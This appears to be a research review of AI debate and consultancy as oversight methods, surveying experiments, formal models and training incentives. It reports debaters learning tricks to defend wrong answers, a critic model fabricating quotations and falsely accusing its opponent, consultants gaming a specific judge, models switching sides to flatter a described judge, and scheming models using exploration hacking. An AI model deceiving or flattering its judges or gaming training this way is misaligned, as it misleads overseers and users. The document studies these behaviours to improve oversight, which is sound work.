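The judges in the early studies had no opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultation with one. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15.2 points for participants with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant.

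Rahman and colleagues also report the consultancy results according to whether the consultant was right. Pooled across all participants, accuracy was about 84% when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If the consultant had been right 88% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, their overall accuracy would have been

0.88 × 84% + 0.12 × 37% ≈ 78%.

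That is above the 70.1% for assigned debate, yet these judges would still have believed most of the false claims put to them.

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments in 2026, again with assigned sides. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate improved these judges' accuracy, as the first section described, but consultancy did not, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best results came from combining several people's verdicts after a debate and giving more weight to more confident judges, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

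Accuracy after a debate means little without the accuracy before it, as their language-model judges show. When the researchers gave the judges no particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before reading the debates to 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Its final score is still far above 50%, so that score alone would not show the drop.

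An average can also combine opposite effects. Carro and colleagues told the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a true general belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half. Its overall accuracy barely changed after debate. The debates mostly strengthened what the judge already believed, so its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one.

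### A formal model with an advocate on each side

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask how a judge should pick a winner when each side has an advocate that only wants to win. The judge initially considers both sides equally likely to deserve the win and announces a rule in advance. The rule's error is the probability that the wrong side wins, which is 1 − p in the running example.

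In their illustration, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly helped or harmed productivity, and one economist argues for each view. Of 40 relevant cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician does not know which side has the 32 and has time to check only four examples from each economist. Both economists can find four genuine examples, so the examples alone do not settle the question.

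The politician can still test which economist has more examples to choose from. One of Heckett and Conitzer's rules is to announce a random ranking of all possible submissions and pick the economist whose submission ranks higher. If each economist submits one example, the side with 32 of the 40 examples has an 80% chance of holding the top-ranked one and winning. If each submits a set of four, the stronger side can form 35,960 sets and the weaker side only 70, so the stronger side wins with probability 35,960/36,030, or about 99.8%.

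Under this rule, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the weaker side's share of the available submissions. If the advocates know each other's options, other rules can reduce the error faster. Finding an ideal rule for an arbitrary debate is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so an efficient general method would also efficiently solve a large class of other hard search problems.

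The ranking, which has nothing to do with wages, works because the side that deserves to win has more verifiable arguments available and neither side can invent any. If the wrong side has more usable material, the same rule favours it. Khan and colleagues also expect useful debates to need verifiable evidence. Without their quotation checker, a debater with the false answer could make up a story to fit it.

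### From a judge's accuracy to a debater's answer

Heckett and Conitzer's advocates never choose a side, and neither do the debaters in assigned-side experiments. These experiments can show whether a judge tends to find the truth when both answers have a defender, but not which answer a debater would give after training.

A judge who is right in 70% of assigned debates might lead debaters who choose their own sides to the true answer on every question, or on only 70% of questions. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by running many assigned debates on each question and reporting the results for each question separately. Even then, predicting which answers debaters would choose assumes that training finds the better answer and that the judge's accuracy on each question stays the same as the debaters improve.

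Julian Michael described the same gap in his talk, saying that debate had helped supervisors become more accurate but that the goal is to train more accurate models. Elasky and colleagues come closer to the training problem by having a stronger model write the answer to be debated. They then test whether a weaker judge rewards that answer more accurately after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer.

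## What training on assigned sides rewards

When experimenters only test existing models, assigning sides affects what the accuracy figures mean. When they also use the verdicts as rewards, it affects what the debaters learn. In the running example, suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each debate to decide which copy of the model argues for T and which for F. A debater earns 0.4 on average when it draws T and −0.4 when it draws F, so its overall average is

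½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 0.

When a coin flip assigns each debater's answer, a debater can increase its reward only by arguing better for the answer it gets. If it could choose, it could also increase its reward by picking T more often.

Suppose the model has a weaker and a stronger speech for each answer and uses them equally often. Against an average opponent, the speeches might do as follows.

| Speech | Chance of winning | Average reward | Reward minus the side's average |
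|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, for T | 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stronger, for T | 80% | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Weaker, for F | 20% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Stronger, for F | 40% | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The stronger speech for F still loses more often than it wins. But the gap in average reward between the stronger and weaker speeches is exactly the same for F as for T, so training reinforces the stronger speech equally on either assigned side. This is true whether the stronger speech for F uses better evidence or a better-hidden distortion, as long as the judge cannot tell which. A speech for F admitting that T is right would earn close to −1, well below the −0.4 average for F, so training would make such admissions rarer.

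A model can learn to ignore an instruction to be wrong if the reward works against it. In one version of their mathematics runs, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong final answers. She did so at first, but later in training she ignored the prompt and solved the problems, apparently because correct solutions were the easier way to win. Her peak accuracy was about the same as without the prompt. A debater assigned F cannot win by arguing for T instead, because a verdict for T counts as a loss.

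### Comparing a speech with an average

Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a baseline, usually an average reward, from each reward before they update the model. Speeches become more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it. An experimenter could use one average for all debates (0 in the running example) or a separate average for each side of each question (0.4 for T and −0.4 for F).

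With one average for all debates, both speeches for T score above the baseline and both speeches for F score below it. This gap between the sides cancels out in training, so it doesn't push the model towards the truth. The model writes speeches for T only when the prompt assigns it T, and the probabilities of all the speeches it could write in reply to that prompt must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. Only the difference between the stronger and the weaker speech has a lasting effect, and that difference is 0.4 with either baseline.

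In symbols, let x be a prompt that includes the assigned side, r(s) the reward for speech s, and b the baseline. The expected update is

Σ P(s | x) × (r(s) − b) × ∇log P(s | x),

where the sum runs over all possible speeches and ∇log P(s | x) is the change in the model's weights that makes s more likely. The part that contains b equals −b × ∇Σ P(s | x). Since the probabilities always sum to 1, that gradient is zero, whatever the value of b.

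The baseline affects how noisy the updates are. If a small batch includes only the weaker speech for T, training with a single overall average as the baseline will reinforce that speech. Each verdict gives a reward of +1 or −1, so the reward's average squared distance from an overall average of 0 is 1. Its average squared distance from its own side's average is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If p were 0.9, the side averages would be 0.8 and −0.8, and the average squared distance from them would fall to 0.36. Separate averages therefore help most on questions where one side is much easier to defend.

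*SPIRAL* (2025), a framework for training language models through self-play on zero-sum games, keeps a separate average for each game and role for this reason. In debate, the experimenter can calculate an average for each side of a question without knowing which side is true, but would need an answer key to pool all the true sides into one average and all the false sides into another.

### Two training runs

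At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan led an early attempt to train debaters on assigned sides and reported on it in 2023. The debaters and the judge started from versions of Claude 2. One model argued for each of two possible answers to a question about a passage, writing each argument without seeing the other. The judge could not read the passage, but a program marked which quotations were genuine. The reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, positive for the side the judge preferred and negative for the other.

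In initial experiments with a fixed judge, the debater found a stylistic trick for defending wrong answers. It granted that the correct answer looked right at first glance, then asserted that a closer look favoured the wrong one. The trick stopped being a problem once the researchers began training the judge on the correct answers while the debater trained.

Over 50 steps of this joint training, judge accuracy on 500 unseen questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became better at winning, but the researchers found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so the gain in accuracy may have come mostly from training the judge. Bowman (2023) viewed the same project more favourably in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, stressing that accuracy rose even as the debaters defending wrong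 answers became more effective.

Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the judge fixed while the debaters trained. They first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments from earlier debate experiments. Without this step, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

Each debater gave two speeches and could read its opponent's first speech before giving its second. On each of the trained debater's turns, the researchers sampled two alternative speeches and continued the debate from each. They scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in the answer it defended, averaged over the debates that continued from it. Each round of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches, drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions.

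Their algorithm was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between pairs of outputs. It turned the two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If the judge's confidence matches the chances of winning in the first table, the speeches for T score 0.8 and 0.6 and the speeches for F score 0.4 and 0.2. The scores in each pair differ by 0.2, so both pairs produce a target of about 80%, and the algorithm reinforces the better speech for F as strongly as the better speech for T. Because the algorithm only compares speeches for the same side, it has the same effect as using a separate average for each side.

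The starting model won 31% of debates against other versions from the same training run, and the fully trained model won 67%. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, although the debaters' training did not use the correct answers. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the stories.

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. They compared debate with three ways of using these consultants, averaging the results over different stages of training.

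| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the correct answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, read separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for most of debate's advantage. But training increased the judge's acceptance of the consultants' answers from 36% to 50% without making the judge more accurate. The consultants also seem to have learned tricks specific to their judge. The debaters' win rates under a different judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

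The two debaters' rewards always add up to zero, so they cannot show whether judge accuracy is improving. In the running example, if both copies learn to sound more confident and this helps each side equally, p stays at 0.7. If they learn to find better quotations and the story contains more good ones for T, p rises. A trick that works mainly for wrong answers, like the one in the Anthropic experiments, lowers p. The 4-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues measured suggests that what their debaters learned helped the true side more, on balance.

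More recent training experiments have moved away from assigned answers. Kenton and colleagues cite the Anthropic and New York University runs as earlier work that assigned debaters a wrong answer half the time. They instead let Alice write her own solution. Wells and colleagues also let the proposer choose. Carro and colleagues assigned sides in their 2026 experiments but did not train their debaters. The evidence from training on assigned sides therefore comes mainly from two reading-comprehension experiments with models far weaker than today's.

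### The case that it trains a dishonest advocate

Irving and colleagues avoided assigned sides partly because they did not want to train a model explicitly to deceive. The worry can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. In half of its debates, the model argues for an answer it believes to be false.
2. Training reinforces those arguments when they persuade the judge.
3. The resulting habit carries over to what the model does outside debates.

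If all three are true, training on assigned sides makes a model more likely to deceive its users.

The "half" in the first premise comes from the coin. If the model believes one of the two answers, half the time the coin assigns it the other one, however much it knows. Suppose its beliefs are right on 88 questions out of 100. In 50 debates where it argues against its beliefs, it will defend a false answer about 44 times and a true one about 6 times. Neither training run tested this premise directly, because both tracked which answer was correct rather than which one the model believed.

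One reply is that the judge knows each debater has to defend an assigned answer and that at least one of those answers is wrong. A defence lawyer who asks for an acquittal is not lying about their own opinion, and neither is a debater who argues for F. This justifies defending the assigned answer, but not everything the debater says to support it. A debater that invents a quotation still deceives the judge. Quotation checkers catch invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can also mislead. In one debate from the 2024 run, the question was why a family was travelling together. A trained debater claimed they were travelling to make money, and as proof quoted the grandfather's boast about a fortune he had already made.

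An audience member at Bowman's talk raised a related objection. Scientists usually look for the truth through peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe and reviewers look for faults. Nobody has to argue for something they think is false. Bowman answered that peer review works because people can usually assume that someone who wants to argue for a claim believes it, but that researchers should not assume this about language models. Bowman thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was a closer comparison. This distrust is a good reason for a judge to want both sides argued, but Bowman's answer does not address what the debaters learn from arguing them.

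Training experiments support the second premise. Persuasive arguments for F earn more reward than weak ones, and the Anthropic debater learned a trick for defending wrong answers. The mathematics runs are a more extreme example. Bob's reward made him argue against every solution. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning step and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, Bob routinely made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him.

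Because a fair coin assigns the sides, each model defends true answers as often as false ones. Training therefore rewards persuasion rather than falsehood, which a model might learn to favour if it defended only false answers. But a model that argues equally hard for whichever side it is assigned has still learned to ignore the truth when choosing its arguments.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael replied, much as the 2018 proposal did, that opponents can expose lies and judges can reject arguments made in bad faith. If judges do this reliably, a fabricated speech for F would score below an honest attempt to make the best case for F, so training would discourage fabrication. Bob's success with invented quotations shows that this effect depends on the judge.

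### Whether the habit spreads

The third premise matters most for users, and it is the least tested. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason to take it seriously in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that training a model on a response makes it more like the kind of character who would respond that way. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have also expressed a desire to harm people, since someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is probably malicious in other ways. By the same reasoning, training a model to defend falsehoods might make it more deceptive in general.

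The same theory also supports the reply that the role is public. If the prompt asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the character follows instructions, and Marks and colleagues note that models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost completely prevented three narrow datasets from causing wider misbehaviour, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in the misalignment that reward hacking caused during production training. A debate prompt that openly assigns a side might work similarly.

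If it does, it might also limit the benefits of debate training. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), includes a mathematical model in which a trait learned under a special prompt may transfer only partly to ordinary use. When transfer is weak, desirable traits hardly carry over either. A debate prompt that stopped a habit of misleading people from carrying over might therefore also stop a habit of looking for good evidence.

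These experiments did not involve debaters. Radhakrishnan's team and Arnesen and colleagues measured how often debaters won and how accurate the judge was, not whether the debaters became less honest elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues leave the connection between debate training and deception to future work. Their mathematics runs provide indirect evidence, because Alice and Bob shared weights. With the weakened judge, Alice's accuracy improved by a similar amount whether or not the researchers had prompted Bob to mislead, but accuracy at mathematics is weak evidence of honesty with users.

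Developers could also avoid the problem by not deploying the debater. Bowman did not expect debate to become a widely used product, and saw it as a last resort or a way to check safety and test other methods for getting truthful answers. In a post about their mathematics runs, Kenton and colleagues write that they would keep only Alice's first response at deployment. They accept that "Bob may lie", since his job, like a defence attorney's, is to make the strongest case he can. But Bob shares weights with Alice, and discarding his speeches does not undo the effect of his training on those weights. Giving each role its own weights would avoid this, but would take twice as much memory.

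An assigned-side debate has no equivalent of Alice's first response, because neither debater picks an answer. To get answers, a developer would have to run a debate for every question or train a separate model on the verdicts from many debates. In the running example, if the judge's verdicts are independent, the majority verdict from five debates is T about 84% of the time. A model trained on these majority verdicts would learn mostly from correct labels and would never practise defending F. But on a question where p is 0.3, the majority verdict would be F about 84% of the time, and the model would learn the judge's mistake. Neither of the two training runs included this extra step.

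Developers who did deploy the debater would also need a different safety argument from the one Buhl and colleagues outline. Their argument requires a game in which both debaters answer honestly when each plays its best strategy. A debater assigned F cannot meet that condition.

### A contest on every question

The main advantage of assigning sides is that debaters disagree on every question, even after they would have chosen the same answer if they could. Every debate provides speeches to learn from on both sides.

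The debater defending T also keeps facing an opponent that is learning to defend F. This addresses the worry in the 2018 proposal that honest debaters might forget how to expose lies.

Assigned sides help most on questions the model gets wrong. Suppose it chooses the false answer, F, 95% of the time. If the debaters choose their own sides, both will defend F in about 90% of debates. Assigning sides by coin toss ensures that one debater defends the true answer, T, as long as the experimenter has included it as one of the two answers. The verdicts can then reveal an error that the model would not have found by choosing its own side, although the debaters' rewards do not correct it.

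The evidence is mixed on how much a debater gains from an opponent that improves alongside it. In preliminary mathematics runs, Kenton and colleagues used a fixed model as the critic, and debate did no better than training without a critic. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling instead of training and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. In both cases the proposer chose its own answer, so neither result directly measures how much a debater gains from practising against an opponent assigned a false answer.

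The two assigned-side runs offer little evidence that debaters learned to refute each other. The Anthropic debaters never saw their opponents' arguments. The debaters in the 2024 run saw them, but judges were as accurate after one speech from each side, before either could reply, as they were after two. These debaters may have learned to present better evidence than their opponents without learning to expose a false argument.

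## Letting the main speaker choose its answer

Training on assigned sides cannot reward a model for picking the right answer, but if both debaters choose freely, they soon have nothing to argue about. Open consultancy and open debate compromise by letting only one speaker choose. In open debate, the protagonist chooses an answer and the antagonist must defend the opposite one.

In the running example, the protagonist of an open debate earns 0.4 on average for choosing T and −0.4 for choosing F. This 0.8 difference is twice T's advantage under free choice, because when the protagonist switches from F to T, its opponent must switch from T to F. The judge also hears a case for both answers in every debate. If the protagonist has wrongly settled on F, the antagonist argues for T and wins 70% of the time, so the protagonist keeps losing reward for its mistake.

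The probability p has no meaning in open consultancy, because nobody argues for the other answer. Two other probabilities replace it. The judge assigns probability c(T) to T after hearing only the best case for T, and probability c(F) to F after hearing only the best case for F.

### Why a speaker trained to persuade might choose the truth

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger had in mind an expert model that knows more than its judge and may be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people who supervise it. Letting such a model decide what to argue for sounds reckless. Roger's training procedure for yes-or-no questions nevertheless does so:

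1. The expert picks a side.
2. The expert writes a justification for that side.
3. The judge reads it and estimates how likely the side is to be correct. That estimate is the expert's reward.

After training, the user asks the expert to pick a side and takes that side as the answer, without consulting the judge. In ordinary consultancy, a coin flip determines the expert's side in step 1, and the user follows the judge's verdict.

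Suppose c(T) is 0.9 and c(F) is 0.7. In ordinary consultancy, a judge who accepts anything that seems more likely than not will accept both cases and be right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that 0.7 is suspiciously low for a true answer to this kind of question. An open consultant earns 0.9 for choosing T and 0.7 for choosing F, so training pushes it towards T even if it would prefer to mislead. This requires only that c(T) is larger than c(F), because the consultant makes the comparison that the judge cannot.

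If both numbers are 0.9, the argument fails, because a scheming expert can choose F without penalty, while ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that if a supervisor knows the judge can't tell good justifications from bad on some question, the supervisor should toss a coin instead of asking the model.

He also points out that ordinary training from human feedback is already close to open consultancy. The model chooses which answer to give, and a reward model scores how good the answer looks. One difference is that reward models usually score more than persuasiveness. Another is that a reward model may have learned the correct answers to many questions from its training data, which cannot happen on questions that nobody knows how to answer.

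### When the judge's reactions are mostly noise

Roger makes the stronger claim that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. His first toy model assumes that truth is only slightly more convincing than falsehood and that the judge's reactions vary a lot. Say the judge's confidence averages 0.51 after an argument for T and 0.49 after an argument for F, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each average. A judge who compares one argument from each side and picks the more convincing one is right with probability

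Φ(0.02 / (0.2 × √2)) = Φ(0.07) ≈ 53%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and the √2 appears because both arguments vary. Debate is hardly better than a coin toss here.

If a consultant has only the averages, its expected value is 0.51 for choosing T and 0.49 for choosing F, so it picks T on every question. Training pools verdicts from many questions, so it can teach the consultant these averages. After about 800 arguments on each side, the 0.02 gap between them is twice its standard error.

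Roger assumes that the noise on the two sides is independent, that the consultant cannot predict it, and that presenting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is. He calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic. The result is very sensitive to the second assumption. If the consultant can foresee part of the noise, perhaps because it knows that this judge likes familiar conclusions, it will choose F whenever the foreseeable part favours F by more than 0.02. If that part has a standard deviation of s on each side, the consultant picks T with probability Φ(0.02 / (s × √2)).

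| Foreseeable part of the noise (s) | How often the consultant picks T |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 61% |
| 0.2 (all of it) | 53% |

A consultant that can foresee variations of 0.02, a tenth of the total spread, gets about a quarter of the questions wrong. Every verdict in training gives it more information about what the judge likes. Roger expected the models of early 2024 to be fairly bad at predicting, without practice, when the wrong answer would be easier to argue for. That is a reason to trust the result for those models, but a weaker reason to trust it for models that have trained against the same judge for a long time.

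His second toy model also depends on the expert not knowing something about the judge. The expert supports its answers with quotations, but it does not know that the judge reads only Spanish. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, the judge is certain of the right answer on those and guesses on the rest, so debate is right 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50% = 51% of the time. The consultant sees only that the judge occasionally recognises the truth and cannot predict when, so its best strategy is always to argue for the truth. If it worked out which language the judge reads, it could argue for any answer on the other 98%.

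Debate can get the same protection from noise. Roger suggests "distilled debate", in which an expert learns to predict which side would win a debate and the user takes the prediction as the answer. In the first toy model, an accurate predictor gives T a 53% chance of winning, so it always predicts T. Distilled debate keeps the benefit of an opponent who can point out mistakes, but users no longer see a debate they could check for themselves.

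Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY reading test if researchers trained the expert with reinforcement learning. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants on QuALITY later that year but assigned them sides, so their results do not settle this prediction.

### Reasoning before committing to a side

Free choice also changes how a speaker can use its own reasoning. Some mathematical claims can be settled only by a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater with an assigned side takes a risk by doing such a calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support the opponent. Training on assigned sides therefore discourages open calculation and favours arguments that work backwards from the assigned answer.

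An open consultant can do the calculation first and pick its side afterwards. Roger adds that a judge might reasonably see this as a sign of good faith, since the speaker started reasoning without knowing which answer it would reach. He gave even odds that a consultant working this way would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

Julian Michael replied in the comments that debaters could do this too. A model can generate many lines of reasoning, see which answers they reach, and let the reward act on that whole process. Roger agreed that this is often a good way to produce the case for the correct answer. It might be terrible for the wrong answer, because a model that keeps generating calculations until one reaches the wrong result selects for calculations with errors. The debater on that side would need to write its justification after the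 fact.

Roger's compromise is to show the judge the open consultant's reasoning as evidence, alongside arguments from debaters with fixed sides, who can attack that reasoning. He suspects that on some tasks the reasoning would be so much stronger as evidence than anything the debaters wrote that calling the result a debate would be odd.

Kenton and colleagues kept each speaker's thinking private in their 2024 experiments and in the 2026 mathematics runs. A model that chooses its side can still calculate before committing, but the judge sees only the finished argument and cannot tell whether the reasoning or the conclusion came first.

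### Whether truth keeps its advantage without an opponent

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with more persuasive debaters, objected to the premise that c(T) is larger than c(F). In a comment on *Open consultancy*, he argued that how convincing a judge finds an argument depends on the protocol. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge who saw only one of them might accept whichever one they saw. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and comparing them exposes the bad one.

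In debate, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one, as 0.7 and 0.3 do in the running example. The judge's confidence in two separate consultancies need not add up to anything in particular. The same debate result is therefore compatible with very different incentives for a lone speaker:

| c(T), judge hears only the case for T | c(F), judge hears only the case for F | Best choice in open consultancy | Best choice in open debate (p = 0.7) |
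|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | T | T |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | either | T |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | F | T |

Khan did not object to open consultancy in the first row, where he thought any of these methods would work. He was worried about the other rows, where a scheming consultant would mislead whenever it could, and picking its answer by coin toss would be safer than letting it choose. He expected such cases to be common when the model knows much more than the judge, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. He thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, which tries to get safe work out of possibly scheming models when people have limited capacity to audit them.

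Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very smart models, largely because interactions between arguments are often important. He also accepted that he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over ordinary consultancy. But he thought only experiments could show when these interactions start to matter and on which tasks.

Michael's main objection was that Roger's argument applies to debate as well as consultancy, since the reward for winning debates can also shape which answer a debater chooses. Such a debater should pick the answer it thinks most likely to win, then defend it against the next most likely. The judge could even see the model's estimate of each answer's chance of winning. Roger replied that he had not really considered debate as a source of reward, and agreed that it would then have the benefits of open consultancy.

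This holds in the noise model, where a protagonist that knows only the averages will choose T every time, even though the judge gets only 53% of individual debates right. Training the choice on many verdicts cancels the noise, and a protocol can do that with or without an opponent. Michael's version also covers questions with more than two possible answers, where "the opposite answer" would otherwise be undefined.

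Both protocols share a problem with judges who learn to trust the speaker. If the speaker's choices are right 88% of the time, a judge who knows this starts out 88% confident. Suppose the judge then reads an argument of a kind that accompanies wrong answers twice as often as right ones. Starting from even odds, its confidence would fall to 33%. Starting from 88%, it falls only to

0.88 / (0.88 + 2 × 0.12) ≈ 79%,

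and the judge still accepts the answer. Roger foresaw that a judge trained alongside an open consultant might end up giving it the maximum reward every time, which would stop the consultant from improving. He would instead train the judge on assigned consultancies with known answers, and have it score an open consultant as though a coin had picked the side. Michael suggested concentrating supervision on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, which would bring the odds back towards even.

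Roger also lists dangers that an opponent does not remove. A scheming model might cause a catastrophe with a few actions before training could correct it. It might use exploration hacking, which means avoiding good arguments for an inconvenient answer so that training has nothing to reinforce. Or it might become so persuasive that true and false answers are equally easy to defend.

### The first measurements

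In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy on the nine tasks described earlier. They reused existing consultancies and debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for each of two assigned answers. They had also asked the same model to answer each question directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's direct answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater with the matching answer as the protagonist.

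So no speaker chose a side during the game. The prompts told each one that it would be assigned an answer, and told consultants to remember that the primary objective was winning, "not absolute honesty". The judges did not know that either answer was the model's own choice, which happens to be close to the ignorance Roger recommends. None of the speakers had trained for the game.

The model's direct answer was correct on 88% of questions whose source text the judge could not see, 84% of text questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of questions with images. In Roger's version, the user takes the speaker's choice as the final answer, so these would be the accuracy figures before any training. Kenton and colleagues instead looked at the judge's verdicts, because those would become the reward.

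In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had the right answer or the wrong one, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, judges sided with the main speaker's answer less often than in open consultancy, or at most equally often. They did a little worse when that answer was right, but much better when it was wrong.

Overall, judges were not more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy. On questions with a hidden source text, they were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and weaker judges did worse in open debate. The speaker's high success rate partly explains this. If the speaker is right on 88% of questions and an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy on those questions by one percentage point, that loss cancels a gain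 of more than 7 points on the questions the speaker gets wrong. At 84% it cancels a gain of about 5 points, and at 71% about 2.4.

For training, however, the important quantity is how much more reward a right choice earns than a wrong one. With a and b again standing for the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, a right choice is more likely to win by

a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1.

Some invented figures show how far this can diverge from overall accuracy when the speaker is right 88% of the time:

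| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts right answers (a) | 90% | 80% |
| Judge rejects wrong answers (b) | 10% | 50% |
| Overall judge accuracy | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| Extra chance of winning with a right answer | 0 points | 30 points |

With these figures, the judge is more accurate in open consultancy, but the speaker has no reason to prefer right answers. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their real results. They warn that consultancy with a weak judge risks amplifying a model's existing mistakes, and that open debate is less likely to do so.

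This does not quite refute Roger, whose condition compares two answers to the same question. Kenton and colleagues compared right choices on some questions with wrong choices on others, and the model's wrong choices came mostly on harder questions. A judge could find the two groups of choices equally convincing and still find the right answer to each question more convincing than the wrong one. Testing Roger's condition would require comparing the cases for both answers to the same question, particularly on questions the model got wrong.

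Relabelling also limits what the open-debate figures can show. Calling one debater the protagonist changes neither the transcript nor the verdict, so the judge's overall accuracy must be essentially the same as in the original assigned debates. Relabelling only lets researchers separate debates about the model's correct beliefs from debates about its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suggested that future work try a truly open choice, in which both debaters could argue for the same answer.

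Strong judges in newer experiments can be just as trusting of a lone speaker. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in one pairing of Claude models, the judge always agreed with the open consultant, so it caught none of the consultant's errors and its accuracy was 60.8%.

### Choosing what it believes or what will win

Kenton and colleagues used the model's direct answers, which assumes that a speaker would argue for what it believes. Roger's argument is about a speaker that picks whichever answer will persuade the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these two motives.

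The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

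Before each debate or consultancy, the researchers told a model that its goal was to convince the judge and asked it to choose a side to defend. They also gave it a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's belief. If a model had put duty above retribution, for example, they might describe its judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

When the models had a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to hold, but they rarely did so without a description. The difference was highly significant in both debate and consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Having an opponent therefore did not reliably stop models from abandoning their beliefs.

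This fits the noise model well. A speaker that knows nothing about its judge has no better guide than its own view of the question. A description of the judge lets the speaker predict some of the judge's reactions, and it then chooses its answer to suit them. These models had not trained on any verdicts, and a short description was enough to make them switch.

The debates also included a real version of open debate, a sequential format in which one model chose its side and spoke first, and its opponent had to take the other side. Speaking first was a handicap, because the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. The results do not show whether choosing a side made up for this, and Carro and colleagues list the effect of choosing a side on win rates as an open question.

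The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character in the description. The win rates of models that switched sides to please a vindictive judge therefore cannot show whether this kind of flattery works.

Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness by having every model argue both sides of each question and calculating Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they believed in. They also won more consultancies when defending that side, whether they had chosen it or the researchers had assigned it.

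Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. It tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with an average consistency of 84.5% in debates where both sides spoke simultaneously and 77.7% in consultancies. If the four models and the judge mostly agreed about the dilemmas, the judge would already favour the side a debater believed in, and sincerity would explain little of the result.

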